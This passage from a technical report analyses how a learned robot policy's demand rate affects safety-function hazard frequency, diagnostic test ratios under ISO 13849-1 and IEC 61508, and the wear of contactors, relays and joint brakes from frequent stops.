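When q = 1, this is the earlier exact result. As q approaches zero, it becomes dλT/2. When dqT is large, somebody will almost certainly notice the failure before the next test, and the hazard frequency approaches λ/q. The example arm covers the whole range.

| Probability of noticing, q | Unprotected demands per failure | Hazard frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
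| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 86 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 281 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 350 | 0.92 |

A realistic value of *q* depends on what the engineer counts as a demand. IEC's 2022 report uses the strict definition, in which a safety demand is a situation that would lead to an accident of a given severity without the safety function. It defines the hazard rate as the rate of such accidents that occur despite the function. People usually notice serious injuries, so for these *q* should be close to 1 and the cap close to λ.

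Values far below 1 arise when the count covers dangerous situations, most of which end without injury. An engineer might count every occasion when a person stands within the minimum separation while the arm moves at full speed. The person may step back in time, or the arm may turn away, and in either case nobody has a reason to inspect the scanner. The failed function can then go unnoticed for weeks while dangerous situations recur, and their frequency can be many times the PFH.

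The two ways of counting are consistent. Suppose the 0.08 events per hour on the example arm are dangerous situations, one in 20 injures somebody when the function has failed, and only an injury leads to an inspection. Then *q* is 0.05, and about 0.051 dangerous situations a year get past the function. One in 20 of those causes an injury, which gives 0.0026 injuries a year, practically equal to λ. The PFH therefore limits injuries even if nobody reports near misses, provided that every injury leads to an inspection of the safety function.

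A learned policy could make that last condition harder to meet. After an accident, the staff may blame the policy's strange motion, retrain the policy and restart the arm without testing the scanner. A bruise may also go unreported. If only half of injuries lead staff to find the fault, the cap on injuries rises to 2λ.

### If the robot keeps working during repair

Finding the fault is not enough if the robot keeps working without protection until it is repaired. Tveit's (2015) master's thesis, *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a single-channel system modelled on a nuclear plant under two policies: shutting the plant down as soon as a test or a demand revealed a failure, and keeping it running during repair. There were ten tests per mean time between failures, and the average repair took 1/200 of that mean time. The table shows the simulated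 hazard rates as multiples of λ.

| Demands between tests, dT | Plant stops for repair | Plant keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 51.3 |

The figures for the plant that stops are close to the exact formula's values of 0.368, 0.900, 0.990 and 0.999. For the plant that keeps running, the hazard rate has no fixed cap. At high demand rates it is close to λ(1 + dR), where *R* is the average repair time, because demands keep arriving at the usual rate during repair.

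Tveit quotes a colleague who considers it unusual to keep operating a single-channel system, but possible if the accident causes only a temporary disruption. On the example arm, working for one day with the scanner bypassed would add 1.9 unprotected demands per failure and raise the hazard frequency from 0.0026 to 0.0077 per year.

Failures that the diagnostics detect can add to the total in the same way. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, leave them out of the PFH of a single channel because the machine stops when one occurs. If the machine keeps running, the chance of a demand before the repair is complete can be substantial. They put that chance at about 14% for one demand a week and a 24-hour repair. At the example arm's demand rate, it would be 85% for the same repair time.

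### Two channels

Many robot safety functions have two channels, either of which can stop the arm. If the channels fail independently, both have to fail in the same test interval before a person is in danger. The PFD is then (λT)²/3, and Rausand and Lundteigen give the PFH as λ²T. Two channels like the example arm's would have a PFH of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD would give 0.0016 events a year, about 230 times as many. This product equals the PFH at dT = 3 for two channels, compared with dT = 2 for one.

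These small numbers rarely determine the risk, because a single cause can disable both channels. If 5% of dangerous failures have such a shared cause, they add 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the PFH, about 20 times the contribution of independent failures. A shared failure acts like the failure of a single channel, so the formulas for one channel apply with 0.05λ in place of λ. Hokstad's main results also cover this common-cause part of a redundant function.

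In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues simulated independent failures in two identical channels across a wide range of demand rates. The conference paper came from the same project as Tveit's thesis. Each channel failed at a constant rate, and a failure stayed hidden until the next test or demand. In one version the plant shut down once both channels had been found faulty, and in the other it kept running.

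At low demand rates, the hazard rate rose in proportion to the demand rate, as the product predicts. At higher demand rates it peaked and then fell, because each demand also revealed a failed channel, which technicians could repair before the other one failed. If the plant kept running during repair, the hazard rate eventually rose again. The peak was highest when tests were far apart and seemed to disappear when they were very frequent.

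Eisinger and colleagues conclude that the usual PFD formula is still safe in this middle range but becomes extremely conservative. They warn that the high-demand formula can give too low a hazard rate there. With shutdown for repair, that formula is about 2λ²R. It assumes that demands reveal every single-channel failure almost immediately, leaving only the repair time R for the second channel to fail. When demands are less frequent, a failed channel stays hidden for longer, and the formula leaves out that time.

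The warning does not extend to λ²T, which takes no credit for demands that reveal failures. Under the same assumptions as the simulation, but with immediate repair, the hazard rate for independent failures is

h = (2λ²/d)[1 + e^(−dT) − 2(1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)].

The hazard frequency peaks at 0.28λ²T when dT is about 2.7. An engineer who uses λ²T therefore overestimates it by a factor of at least 3.6, provided repairs are short compared with the test interval. The term "high-demand formula" is ambiguous for redundant systems, so engineers should check whether their version contains the test interval or only the repair time.

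Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, propose a separate medium-demand mode, which in the subsea oil and gas industry might run from one demand a year to one or two a month. They would rate functions in this range by PFD because they consider PFH too conservative. For a single channel tested yearly, PFH is much too high by the exact formula only near the lower end of the range. It is 2.7 times too high at one demand a year but only 9% too high at one a month. For two independent channels, when every demand reveals their failures, λ²T is about five times too high at one demand a year and seven times at one a month.

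Their paper also separates critical demands, which can end in an accident, from non-critical ones. A blowout preventer, the stack of valves that seals an oil well, may close on a drill pipe to hold it during routine work, but it closes on an uncontrolled flow much less often. The whole system therefore appears to be in high-demand mode although the critical demands are rare. A robot's activations and demands differ in the same way, and only the demands belong in the formulas for *h*.

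### Demands that last

The formulas so far treat a demand as a single instant, and Lundteigen and Rausand say that theirs leave out its duration. But a protective stop may have to hold the arm still for as long as a person stands beside it. If the function fails during that time and the arm starts to move, the person is in danger even though the function worked when the demand began.

Failures during demands of average length *L* add about λdL to the hazard frequency. On the example arm, five-minute demands would occupy 0.7% of the time, so these failures would add at most 0.7% of λ. They cannot push the total above λ if each failure still leads to only one event before repair. When demands are rare, the extra term is 2L/T times the product of demand rate and failure probability, which is negligible for a stop that lasts minutes and a test interval of a year.

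Longer demands need a more detailed model. *Impact of Common Cause Failure on Reliability Performance of Redundant Safety Related Systems*, by Alizadeh and Sriramula, uses a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a rate of moving between each pair. In the paper's account of earlier models, Bukowski included demands on a simple system with detected and undetected failures, Jin and colleagues added repair of undetected failures, and Liu and colleagues extended the approach to two channels but left out common-cause failures. Alizadeh and Sriramula's model includes common-cause failures, the demand rate and the rate at which demands end.

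They tested it on a system that protects a tank of flammable liquid from overpressure and found it robust for redundant functions in low-demand mode. Their argument for the method also applies to a robot with hundreds of demands a year, although the test result does not. They consider fault trees and reliability block diagrams generally unsuitable when demands are both frequent and long. They also describe how one long demand can contain many "sub-demands". A blowout preventer may go years without an uncontrolled flow and then have to hold back the full pressure of the well for hours or weeks.

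### Bursts of demands

Learned policies could produce a similar pattern, since one intervention can lead to the next demand. Suppose the example arm still has 700 demands a year, but they come in 70 bursts that arrive at random, each with ten demands seconds apart.

| Response to a failed function | Separate demands | Bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices before the proof test | 0.92 events a year | 0.92 events a year |
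| Work stops after the first unprotected demand | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| Work stops only after the burst ends | – | 0.026 |

Bursts do not change the product of demand rate and failure probability, because each demand still has the same average chance of finding the function failed. They do change how the events are distributed, since a failed function lets through all ten demands in a burst. The cap on hazard frequency depends on how quickly somebody can react. If an arm strikes a person and swings back two seconds later, nobody has time to reach the emergency stop, so one hidden failure can cause ten events, and the cap rises from λ to 10λ.

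The demand rate times the probability of failure on demand (d × PFD) can also overestimate the hazard frequency when demands come in bursts that are rare compared with proof tests. If work stops after the first unprotected demand in a burst of ten, the other nine never happen, and the hazard frequency is a tenth of d × PFD. An engineer who knows the average demand rate but not the burst size cannot tell which of these corrections applies.

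Bursts of demands after a policy update raise a different problem, because the PFD is an average over the whole test interval. If all of a year's demands came in the month before the yearly proof test, the average probability that the function had already failed when a demand occurred would be 2.5 × 10⁻³, almost twice the usual PFD. If they all came in the month after the test, it would be only 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Technicians could therefore reduce the risk by proof-testing the safety function just before they install a new policy, particularly on a robot that previously made few demands.

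Changes over longer periods make the average demand rate misleading as well. Suppose a policy alternates between 0.1 demands in one test interval and 20 in the next. The exact formula gives hazard frequencies of 0.05λ and 0.95λ, which average 0.50λ. Applying the formula to the average demand rate gives 0.90λ, because the hazard frequency levels off as demands become more frequent. The product of demand rate and failure probability avoids this error because it is proportional to the demand rate, but at 20 demands per interval it gives 10λ instead of 0.95λ.

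## Whether frequent demands reveal faults or outrun the diagnostics

The formulas for hazard frequency treat the hidden-failure rate λ as a fixed property of the hardware. In practice, λ also depends on timing, because a test helps only if it finds a failure before the next demand. Some safety functions check themselves every time they stop the robot, so a policy that triggers many stops leaves faults little time to build up. Others rely on a separate test that runs on its own schedule, and a policy can place demands faster than that test finds faults.

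### Stops that double as tests

Suppose two contactors in series supply the arm's drives, so that either one can cut the power. At each stop, the safety controller opens both and reads a feedback contact on each. If one contactor has welded shut, the other still stops the arm, and the controller blocks a restart until somebody repairs the fault. The controller can't detect the weld earlier because a welded contactor looks the same as a healthy closed one while the arm is running. IEC describes this limit for non-electronic parts in general, which may be impossible to monitor until they change state. Where the controller checks each change of state, frequent demands reduce the risk that faults accumulate.

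With a = 4 activations an hour at random times, a welded contactor stays hidden for 15 minutes on average. If two channels each fail at the example arm's rate of λ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, independent faults disable both only when the second channel fails before an activation reveals the first fault. This happens at a rate of 2λ²/a, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour, compared with 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if a yearly test were the only check. The total PFH barely changes, though, because shared causes still add about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. One activation a month would bring nearly all of the benefit.

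### Functions that rarely operate

IEC uses the term "rarely activated safety function" for a function designed for high-demand mode that may go a year without a demand. Its example is a machine with several guard doors that people open frequently and one that they open less than once a year. Grease, dirt or gumming can disable a part that seldom moves. A PFH calculated from wear alone leaves out these failures, and it falls as the part moves less often.

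IEC gives these maximum intervals between tests:

| Safety function | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| SIL 3, with non-electronic parts | 1 month |
| SIL 2, with non-electronic parts | 12 months |
| Protects the machine itself, under extra conditions | 2 years |

The first two intervals come from IEC 62061 and apply when only a functional test would find a fault before the next demand. For the two-year interval, the designer must show that corrosion, leaks and similar effects don't shorten the life of the components. Every subsystem must also tolerate one fault. SIL 3 further requires either channels that differ in design or continuous checking for faults.

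A learned policy can move a function into this class by improving. If retraining stops the arm from running into its workspace limit, those trips no longer test the limit. The sensor side may be less exposed to undetected faults, because the controller can continuously compare position readings with the threshold, but a contactor at the output still moves only when the arm stops. IEC notes that control systems can record the use of each safety device and alert operators when a test is due. After a policy update, that record is worth checking for functions that are no longer being triggered.

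### The 100-to-1 ratio

A single-channel function has no second contactor to stop the arm when the first has welded, so a periodic test has to find the weld before the next demand. ISO 13849-1 calls this design Category 2: one working channel, plus test equipment that can bring the machine to a safe state. (It has nothing to do with a category 2 stop.) Let *r* be the number of tests per hour. With T = 1/r, the exact formula for hazard frequency gives the chance that a demand arrives after a failure but before the next test:

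1 − (1 − e^(−d/r))/(d/r) ≈ d/(2r).

With 100 tests per demand, the chance is 0.5%, and with 25 it is 2%.

Earlier editions of ISO 13849-1 put the ratio of tests to demands in the simplified method for calculating PL. IEN Europe's *Taking a Long Term View of Machinery Safety* explains that a designer who claimed PL d for a Category 2 function was assuming at least 100 tests between demands. The 2023 edition makes the ratio a general condition of Category 2, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). Tests must occur at least 100 times as often as demands, or a test must run immediately on demand and prevent the hazard. The tests must detect at least 60% of dangerous failures in each part of the channel. Designers must also state the demand rate in the safety requirements specification, which is difficult if nobody has characterized the policy that generates the demands.

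The standard still allows a ratio of 25 to 1 if the designer adds 10% to the PFH. In an example from *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020), the PFH rises from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the function stays at PL d.

IEC 61508-2 is stricter below the threshold. exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions Operating in High Demand* summarizes the 2010 rule, which gives diagnostics full credit if they run at least 100 times as often as demands arrive and shut the system down when they find a dangerous failure. Below a ratio of 100, they get no credit. Under this rule, a policy update that lowers the ratio from 100 to 99 removes all the credit, although the share of failures caught in time hardly changes.

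exida considers the rule excessive. Its founder, Goble, reports that diagnostics deserve about 78% of full credit at only twice the demand rate. The formula above gives 79% at that ratio and 95% at ten to one. But exida is also a certification body, and Goble writes that it must enforce the rule until a peer-reviewed paper justifies another. exida (2017) announced a conference paper on the subject, yet the company's reports still contained the condition seven years later. Schulze and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a PFH of 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a solenoid driver, valid only if demands are at least 100 times rarer than its slowest internal fault detection. With no credit for diagnostics, the figure would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly three times as high.

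IEC 62061 covers diagnostics in clauses 7.4.3 and 7.4.4. According to Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, clause 7.4.4 treats the diagnostics as a function in their own right, which must either be as dependable as the safety function they check or be tested every two years. Designers should check the timing conditions in those clauses rather than assume that the wording of ISO 13849-1 applies.

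### Eight tests an hour or 400

The example arm has a single-channel function in the SIL 2 band, for which IEC's architecture table requires diagnostics that detect at least 90% of dangerous failures. If they detect exactly 90%, the arm has 3 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ detectable ones. The next table adds the detectable failures that are followed by a demand before a test finds them. It assumes that the test equipment never fails and that each failure causes at most one hazardous event before repair.

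| Tests | Tests per true demand | Detectable failures that meet a demand first | Hazard frequency per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 0.5 | 56% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 an hour | 12.5 | 3.9% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 an hour | 25 | 2.0% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 an hour | 100 | 0.5% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 0.08 demands per hour, the 100-to-1 ratio of tests to demands requires 8 tests an hour, or one every 7.5 minutes. If all 4 activations an hour count as demands, it requires 400 tests an hour, or one every 9 seconds.

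The wording of the standards supports 400. IEC's main definition of a demand covers every activation, and the narrower sense is used only to choose between low-demand and high-demand mode. DGUV's summary of ISO 13849-1 also describes the triggering event as what demands the function. According to IBF's comparison of the editions, the 2023 edition defines "demand rate" in entry 3.1.38, and a designer who wants to use the lower figure should start there.

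For calculating risk, 8 true demands an hour is the better figure, since failing to stop for somebody who was never in danger injures nobody. However, it relies on the judgment that only 1 activation in 50 is a true demand. If the share were 1 in 5, a test rate based on 8 demands an hour would give only ten tests per demand, and the hazard frequency would be 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The figure of 400 activations an hour is easier to defend to an assessor because activations can be counted.

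Electronic circuits can usually test themselves every 9 seconds without disturbing the robot, but testing a contactor means opening it, which stops the arm. Even 8 such tests an hour would triple the number of stops.

This timing problem also weakens the argument that the policy can be treated as permanently failed, because the policy can then raise the PFH. If it may place demands at any rate, they could come too often for any periodic test to find a fault first, so the worst-case PFH would have to include every dangerous failure, detectable or not. For the example arm, that is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the stated figure and only SIL 1. It is also well above the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ limit that the 2025 robot standard sets for its option without a second channel.

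### Testing at the moment of the demand

Under the alternative in ISO 13849-1, tests don't have to outpace demands, because each demand starts a test. If the normal stop fails, the test equipment stops the machine in another way before anyone gets hurt. Hauke and colleagues describe a hydraulic machine on which a shut-off valve fails to close. The controller detects the failure and opens an exhaust valve or switches off the pump. The movement then takes longer to stop, so the designer has to allow for that in the safety distance.

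Suppose the example arm's controller needs an extra 0.1 seconds to detect that the first stop has failed and start the second. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would then take 0.6 seconds to stop. The person would walk 0.96 metres and the arm would travel 0.4 metres in that time, so the minimum separation would rise from 1.1 to 1.36 metres before margins. The larger zone would probably cause more stops, but the demand rate would no longer affect whether the test comes in time.

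Hauke and colleagues add that a function that must operate continually can use only this route in Category 2, because no test rate is high enough. IEC 61508-2 has a similar alternative for single-channel functions. Diagnostics receive credit if the test interval and the time needed to reach a safe state add up to less than the process safety time, which is the time between a failure in the machine and the resulting hazardous event.

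For designs that fit neither rule, ISO/TR 13849-3 (2026) offers a method that calculates the PFH with Markov models and allows for different test rates. It could show how much the PFH rises when tests are less frequent. But the 2023 edition made the ratio a condition of Category 2 itself, so a low calculated PFH may not be enough for a designer to claim that category.

### What an ordinary stop leaves untested

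IEC distinguishes a test that checks only the safety system's response from one in which a competent person verifies the whole system. An ordinary activation is at best a test of the response, and only if something compares that response with what should have happened.

An increase in stopping distance is the easiest fault to miss. If the example arm's braking weakened by a third, it would still stop every time, but at 1 metre per second it would need a separation of 1.52 metres instead of 1.1. Most stops wouldn't reveal this, particularly if the policy usually moves the arm slowly or with an empty gripper. IEC therefore includes response times in the periodic verification, along with signs of manipulation and unrecorded changes to hardware or software.

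A stop may also leave part of the hardware unused. The category 2 stops on the Universal Robots arm, for example, leave the drives powered, so thousands of them provide little evidence of whether the contactors could cut the power. Where two channels operate together but nobody compares them, a successful stop shows only that at least one works.

Demands can also be concentrated in one part of a sensor's field. The example arm's 35,040 activations a year may nearly all come from people on one side of the bench. If only 1 in 100,000 comes from behind the arm, a real demand tests the scanner's rear sector about once in three years. That sector is in effect a rarely activated function, even though the scanner as a whole is activated often. A new policy that works from different bins can change which sectors matter without changing the total number of activations.

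The diagnostics also need testing. While the safety function has no fault, working test equipment and test equipment stuck on "no fault" give the same result. Analog Devices shows with a Markov model that after such a silent failure, every dangerous failure of the safety function stays hidden. On the example arm, the rate of hidden failures would then rise tenfold.

In the process industry, Lundteigen and colleagues consider it reasonable to credit successful responses to demands in combination with regular proof tests, and call for guidance on how to do it. The idea resembles a partial proof test, for which HSE, Britain's safety regulator, gives a worked calculation in *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*. If ordinary stops revealed 70% of the example arm's hidden failures, the other 30% would stay hidden until the yearly test. The function would be unavailable for at least 0.3 × λT/2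 of the time, or about three and a half hours a year, however often the policy made the arm stop. HSE restricts its equations to low-demand mode, so an engineer should read this figure as a share of time and not multiply it by 700 demands.

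## Wear of contactors, relays and brakes from frequent stops

Each stop that tests a contactor also wears it a little. The contacts open the same way whether or not anyone is in danger, so wear depends on all activations, not only on true demands. For the example arm, a lifetime calculation using all 35,040 yearly activations gives a contactor life of 37 years, whereas using only the 700 yearly demands gives about 1,900 years.

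### When a part is due for replacement

Electronic parts can fail at any hour, but contacts wear out mainly by operating. Manufacturers therefore rate them by B10D, in operations instead of hours. Dividing B10D by the number of operations a year, *n*, gives the time by which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously:

T10D = B10D/n.

Technicians should replace the part at that point. To calculate a PFH, engineers also need a failure rate. If a tenth of the parts fail within T10D, the average rate is about 0.1/T10D, and its reciprocal is the mean time to dangerous failure:

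MTTF_D = B10D/(0.1 × n).

MTTF_D is ten times T10D, so it is easy to mistake for a much longer working life than the part has.

Annex C of ISO 13849-1 lists typical B10D values for parts whose manufacturer gives none. IFA (2017) reproduces them in its guide to the standard, giving 400,000 cycles for a relay, which switches control signals, and 1,300,000 for a contactor, which switches the power to a motor, both at nominal load. The guide follows the third edition, so designers should check the values against the 2023 edition, though a 2023 IEC example also uses 1,300,000 for a contactor.

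| Part | Operations a year | MTTF_D | T10D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, B10D 400,000 | 35,040 | 114 years | 11.4 years |
| Relay, B10D 400,000 | 350,400 | 11.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Contactor, B10D 1,300,000 | 35,040 | 371 years | 37 years |
| Contactor, B10D 1,300,000 | 350,400 | 37 years | 3.7 years |

Machinery calculations usually assume 20 years of use. At the example arm's normal rate, the relay needs one replacement in that time and the contactor none. If a policy update made the arm stop ten times as often, the relay would need 17 replacements and the contactor five. Tests that open the contacts also count as operations, so adding 8 an hour to the arm's 4 activations would reduce T10D to 12 years for the contactor and less than 4 for the relay.

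Life tests usually give B10, the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed in any way. The standard generally assumes that half of all failures are dangerous, which makes B10D twice B10. The contactor's B10D used to be 2,000,000. According to IFA, the third edition used the contactor product standard's figure of 75% dangerous failures rather than 50%, which lowered B10D to 1,300,000.

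Manufacturers end their tests at B10, so nobody has measured what share of later failures is dangerous. IEC therefore argues that the limit should be T10, the time to reach B10, and calls T10D a compromise. On the example arm, the stricter T10 limit would be 5.7 years for the relay and 28.5 years for the contactor.

### How electrical load wears contacts

When contacts separate under load, an arc forms between them and removes metal. According to IFA, this pitting depends on the voltage, the current, the type of load and how long the current flows, and complete pitting generally ends with the contacts welding together. Without electrical load, only the moving parts wear, and the contacts last much longer. ISO 13849-1 gives a B10D of 20,000,000 for both relays and contactors at up to 20% of their rated load, 50 times the value for relays at nominal load.

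Inductive loads, such as the coils of valves and larger contactors, wear contacts particularly quickly because they keep driving current through the arc. At 4 amperes, B&R rates a safe relay module for 1,000,000 operations with a resistive load but only 120,000 with an inductive load. A designer who used the resistive figure for a relay that switches a valve coil would expect it to last 29 years on the example arm, but it would be due for replacement after 3.4 years.

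General-purpose relays may have no B10D value. Omron's *For relays, what are the values of B10D* suggests using electrical durability as a reference instead. This is 100,000 operations at rated load, which the example arm would reach in 2.9 years. Epson's *Designing a Safe Robot System* gives the normal life of the relay in its robot controller's safeguard circuit as about 20,000 operations, and advises against opening the safeguard unnecessarily while the motors have power. The example arm would reach 20,000 operations in seven months.

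For relays in machine safety systems, IEC's *Electromechanical elementary relays* (2017) specifies the tests from which manufacturers derive B10D, a statistic for defined conditions. ABB's *Functional safety and reliability data for motor starting and protection* (2021) states that B10 is not a guarantee and that a part can fail before reaching it. ABB's contactor figures assume that the contactor carries half its rated current. They match the standard's 1,300,000 cycles for motors drawing up to 370 amperes, but drop to 68,000 for the largest contactors.

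Very low loads can also cause problems. IFA notes that contacts that carry a very small current and operate infrequently can stick together by cold welding, which good design should prevent.

### How extra stops raise the hazard frequency

If λ is constant, more frequent demands barely change the bench arm's hazard frequency, because it is already very close to λ. But for a part that wears, λ rises with the number of stops.

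At 4 operations an hour, a contactor with a B10D of 1,300,000 fails dangerously at a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the diagnostics detect 90% of those failures in time, the contactor contributes 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, about a tenth of the arm's λ. At 40 operations an hour, it contributes 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which raises λ from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The function is still in the SIL 2 band but no longer meets the robot standard's limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ for designs without a second channel. With the relay in place of the contactor, λ would rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, in the SIL 1 band. These increases would be the same if every additional stop were a false alarm.

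IEC calculates a similar limit for a safety function made of four subsystems, each with a B10D of 1,000,000. If the subsystems have a single channel and diagnostics that detect 90% of dangerous failures, the function can meet SIL 2 only up to 12.5 operations an hour.

Better diagnostics can offset the wear. Many contactors have a mirror contact, an auxiliary contact that can't close while a main contact is welded. ABB allows a diagnostic coverage of 99% for a contactor monitored this way, if something else makes the machine safe when the contactor fails to open. At 40 operations an hour, the contactor would then contribute no more to λ than it did at 4 operations an hour with 90% coverage.

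Wear also affects the argument that treats the policy as permanently failed. A worst-case policy would trigger another stop as soon as the arm restarted. If restarting takes one minute, the arm could stop 60 times an hour, and the contactor would reach T10D in two and a half years. An engineer can keep the bound h ≤ PFH by calculating the PFH at that stop rate, or by having the safety controller block restarts after a set number of stops.

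Some manufacturers already attach such a limit to their ratings. The stated performance level of one IDEC safety relay module applies up to 6,336 switching cycles a year at nominal load or 316,800 at low load. The example arm's 35,040 activations a year are more than five times the first limit, and would exceed the second if stops became ten times as frequent. SICK's *T4000 Standard Instrucciones De Operación*, the manual for a safety switch, gives limits of 34,600 and 90,000 operations a year, and the arm would slightly exceed the lower one.

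### Why a constant failure rate misdescribes wear

With a constant failure rate, a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is a reasonable description of electronics during their useful life, but a worn contact is more likely to weld than a new one. The Weibull distribution allows for this. It gives the share of parts that have failed by time *t* as

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β),

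where η is the time by which about 63% have failed and β sets how the failure rate changes with age. At β = 1 the rate is constant, and above 1 it rises. IEC illustrates wear with β = 2 and IFA with β = 3. The table compares the three curves when all of them reach 10% at T10D.

| Age of the part | Constant rate | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of T10D | 5.1% failed | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| T10D | 10% | 10% | 10% |
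| Twice T10D | 19% | 34% | 57% |

The constant rate overestimates failures before T10D, which makes the usual calculation conservative, but it underestimates them afterwards. IEC therefore accepts the PFH formulas only up to T10D. If T10D is less than the usual 20 years, the calculation must end at T10D and the part has to be replaced.

If an update makes the example arm stop ten times as often and nobody changes the maintenance plan, the contactor reaches T10D after 3.7 years but stays in place for 20. The chance that it has failed dangerously by then is 43% if the failure rate is constant, and 95% if failures follow a Weibull curve with β = 2. Replacing contactors after a set number of operations avoids leaving them in place too long, because the replacement interval shortens when the policy causes more stops.

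IEC also derives a PFH directly from the Weibull distribution. For a single channel with β = 2, no diagnostics and a period of use T, it is

PFH ≈ 9.5 λ²T,

where λ is the constant rate calculated from B10D. For the example contactor over 20 years, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about half the constant-rate figure of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. But λ is proportional to the number of operations and appears squared. If technicians replace the contactor every year regardless of use, a tenfold rise in stops multiplies this PFH by 100, from 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The constant-rate figure rises only tenfold, to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, and is still the higher of the two because the contactor never reaches T10D.

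The values of β are illustrative. An engineer needs the manufacturer's test data to apply the Weibull formula to a real contactor. Without that data, it is safer to assume a constant failure rate and replace the contactor at T10D.

### Joint brakes that stop a moving arm

A typical joint brake presses friction surfaces together when it loses power, which keeps the arm from sagging. If the joint is already still, the surfaces hardly slide. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power while the arm is still moving, and the brakes absorb its energy. The sliding wears and heats the linings. Since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a policy that moves the arm twice as fast puts four times as much energy into the brakes at each stop.

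Robot and motor manufacturers warn against using these brakes routinely to stop motion:

- Epson gives a normal brake life of about two years at 100 uses a day, "or about 20,000 times".
- Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* describes the brakes as a means of holding the arm's pose, not of slowing it down. Frequent category 0 stops can wear the brakes and shorten the life of the gears, so the company recommends a controlled stop unless category 0 is necessary.
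- Kollmorgen's *Technical Data Brakes* allows a limited number of emergency stops, which depends strongly on the load, and warns that this use will eventually cause the brake to malfunction.
- Schneider Electric's *Holding Brake* tells users not to exceed the permitted number of brake applications or the permitted kinetic energy, because wear and high temperature reduce the braking force.

Epson's two figures do not agree, since 100 uses a day add up to 20,000 in 200 days, not two years. If the example arm's 96 stops a day were all category 0 stops, brakes like Epson's would last between seven months and two years. A user planning maintenance would have to ask the manufacturer which figure applies to stops from full speed.

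Brakes last much longer when they only hold. Beckhoff's *Holding brake* lists more than 10 million switching cycles for a brake built into a servo motor, 500 times Epson's figure. The two products differ, so sliding may not explain the whole gap. Beckhoff rules out using its brake for regular stopping because the drive does not monitor the brake for wear.

A worn brake is harder to detect than a welded contactor because it still stops the arm but takes longer to do so. The manufacturers' warnings do not state how much torque a brake loses with each stop, so operators need to measure stopping distance over time. Kollmorgen's *AKM2G Instructions* states that its brake data are for a new brake and could change with emergency stops over the brake's life.

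Automatic brake tests can miss an increase in stopping distance. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) describes a test in which the motor pushes against the closed brake, at least once every eight hours or shift, to check that the brake can hold. DGUV points out that passing this static test doesn't prove that the brake can still stop a moving load within the expected distance, because friction behaves differently when the surfaces slide. Detecting a longer stopping distance requires a test stop from a known speed with a known load.

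Worn or oily brake linings can reduce holding torque enough to let a raised arm sink after the motors lose power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. DGUV recommends a redundant device to keep the axis from falling in workplaces where people regularly stay under a vertical axis.

Category 0 stops also put a shock load on the reduction gears between motor and joint. Epson warns that cutting the controller's power during motion can damage the gears and shift the joints from their proper positions. If a joint shifts, the arm's measured position could be wrong, and so could any limit that the safety controller bases on that measurement.

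### Stops that spare the contacts and the brakes

Designers can avoid most of this wear. Many modern drives have a function called safe torque off (STO), which electronically prevents the drive from powering the motor, so no power contacts have to open. In a circuit example for a drive with STO, IFA notes that the main contactor is "no longer absolutely essential".

STO still wears the brakes if it acts while the arm is moving. Doosan Robotics classifies STO as a category 0 stop and applies the brakes at the same time, because the joints would otherwise keep turning. Avoiding this wear requires a controlled stop (category 1 or 2), in which the motors slow the arm.

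| Type of stop | What stops the arm | Power contacts | Joint brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0, with a contactor | Brakes | Open under load | Slide until the arm is still |
| Category 0, with STO | Brakes | Stay closed | Slide until the arm is still |
| Category 1, ending with a contactor | Motors | Open at low current | Close on a still joint |
| Category 1, ending with STO | Motors | Stay closed | Close on a still joint |
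| Category 2 | Motors, which then hold it | Stay closed | Stay open |

A category 1 stop reduces wear even in an arm that uses a contactor, because the contacts open after the motors have stopped the arm and carry little current by then. If the load is also small when the contacts close again, the B10D of 20,000,000 would apply, and the example contactor would reach T10D after 571 years.

ABB's *Product manual* (2021) for a collaborative arm gives other reasons to stop with the motors. The stopping distance is repeatable because it does not depend on brake friction, and it is the shortest possible without a risk of overloading the structure. The brakes also take longer to lose their ability to hold the arm. DGUV likewise prefers category 1 stops where the risk assessment allows them.

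The rest of the circuit may still contain relays. In IFA's example, a relay with a B10D of 400,000 switches one of the drive's STO inputs. It operates 19,200 times a year, which gives a T10D of about 21 years. At the example arm's 35,040 stops a year, the T10D would be 11.4 years. To remove this wear as well, the safety controller has to switch the STO input with transistors.

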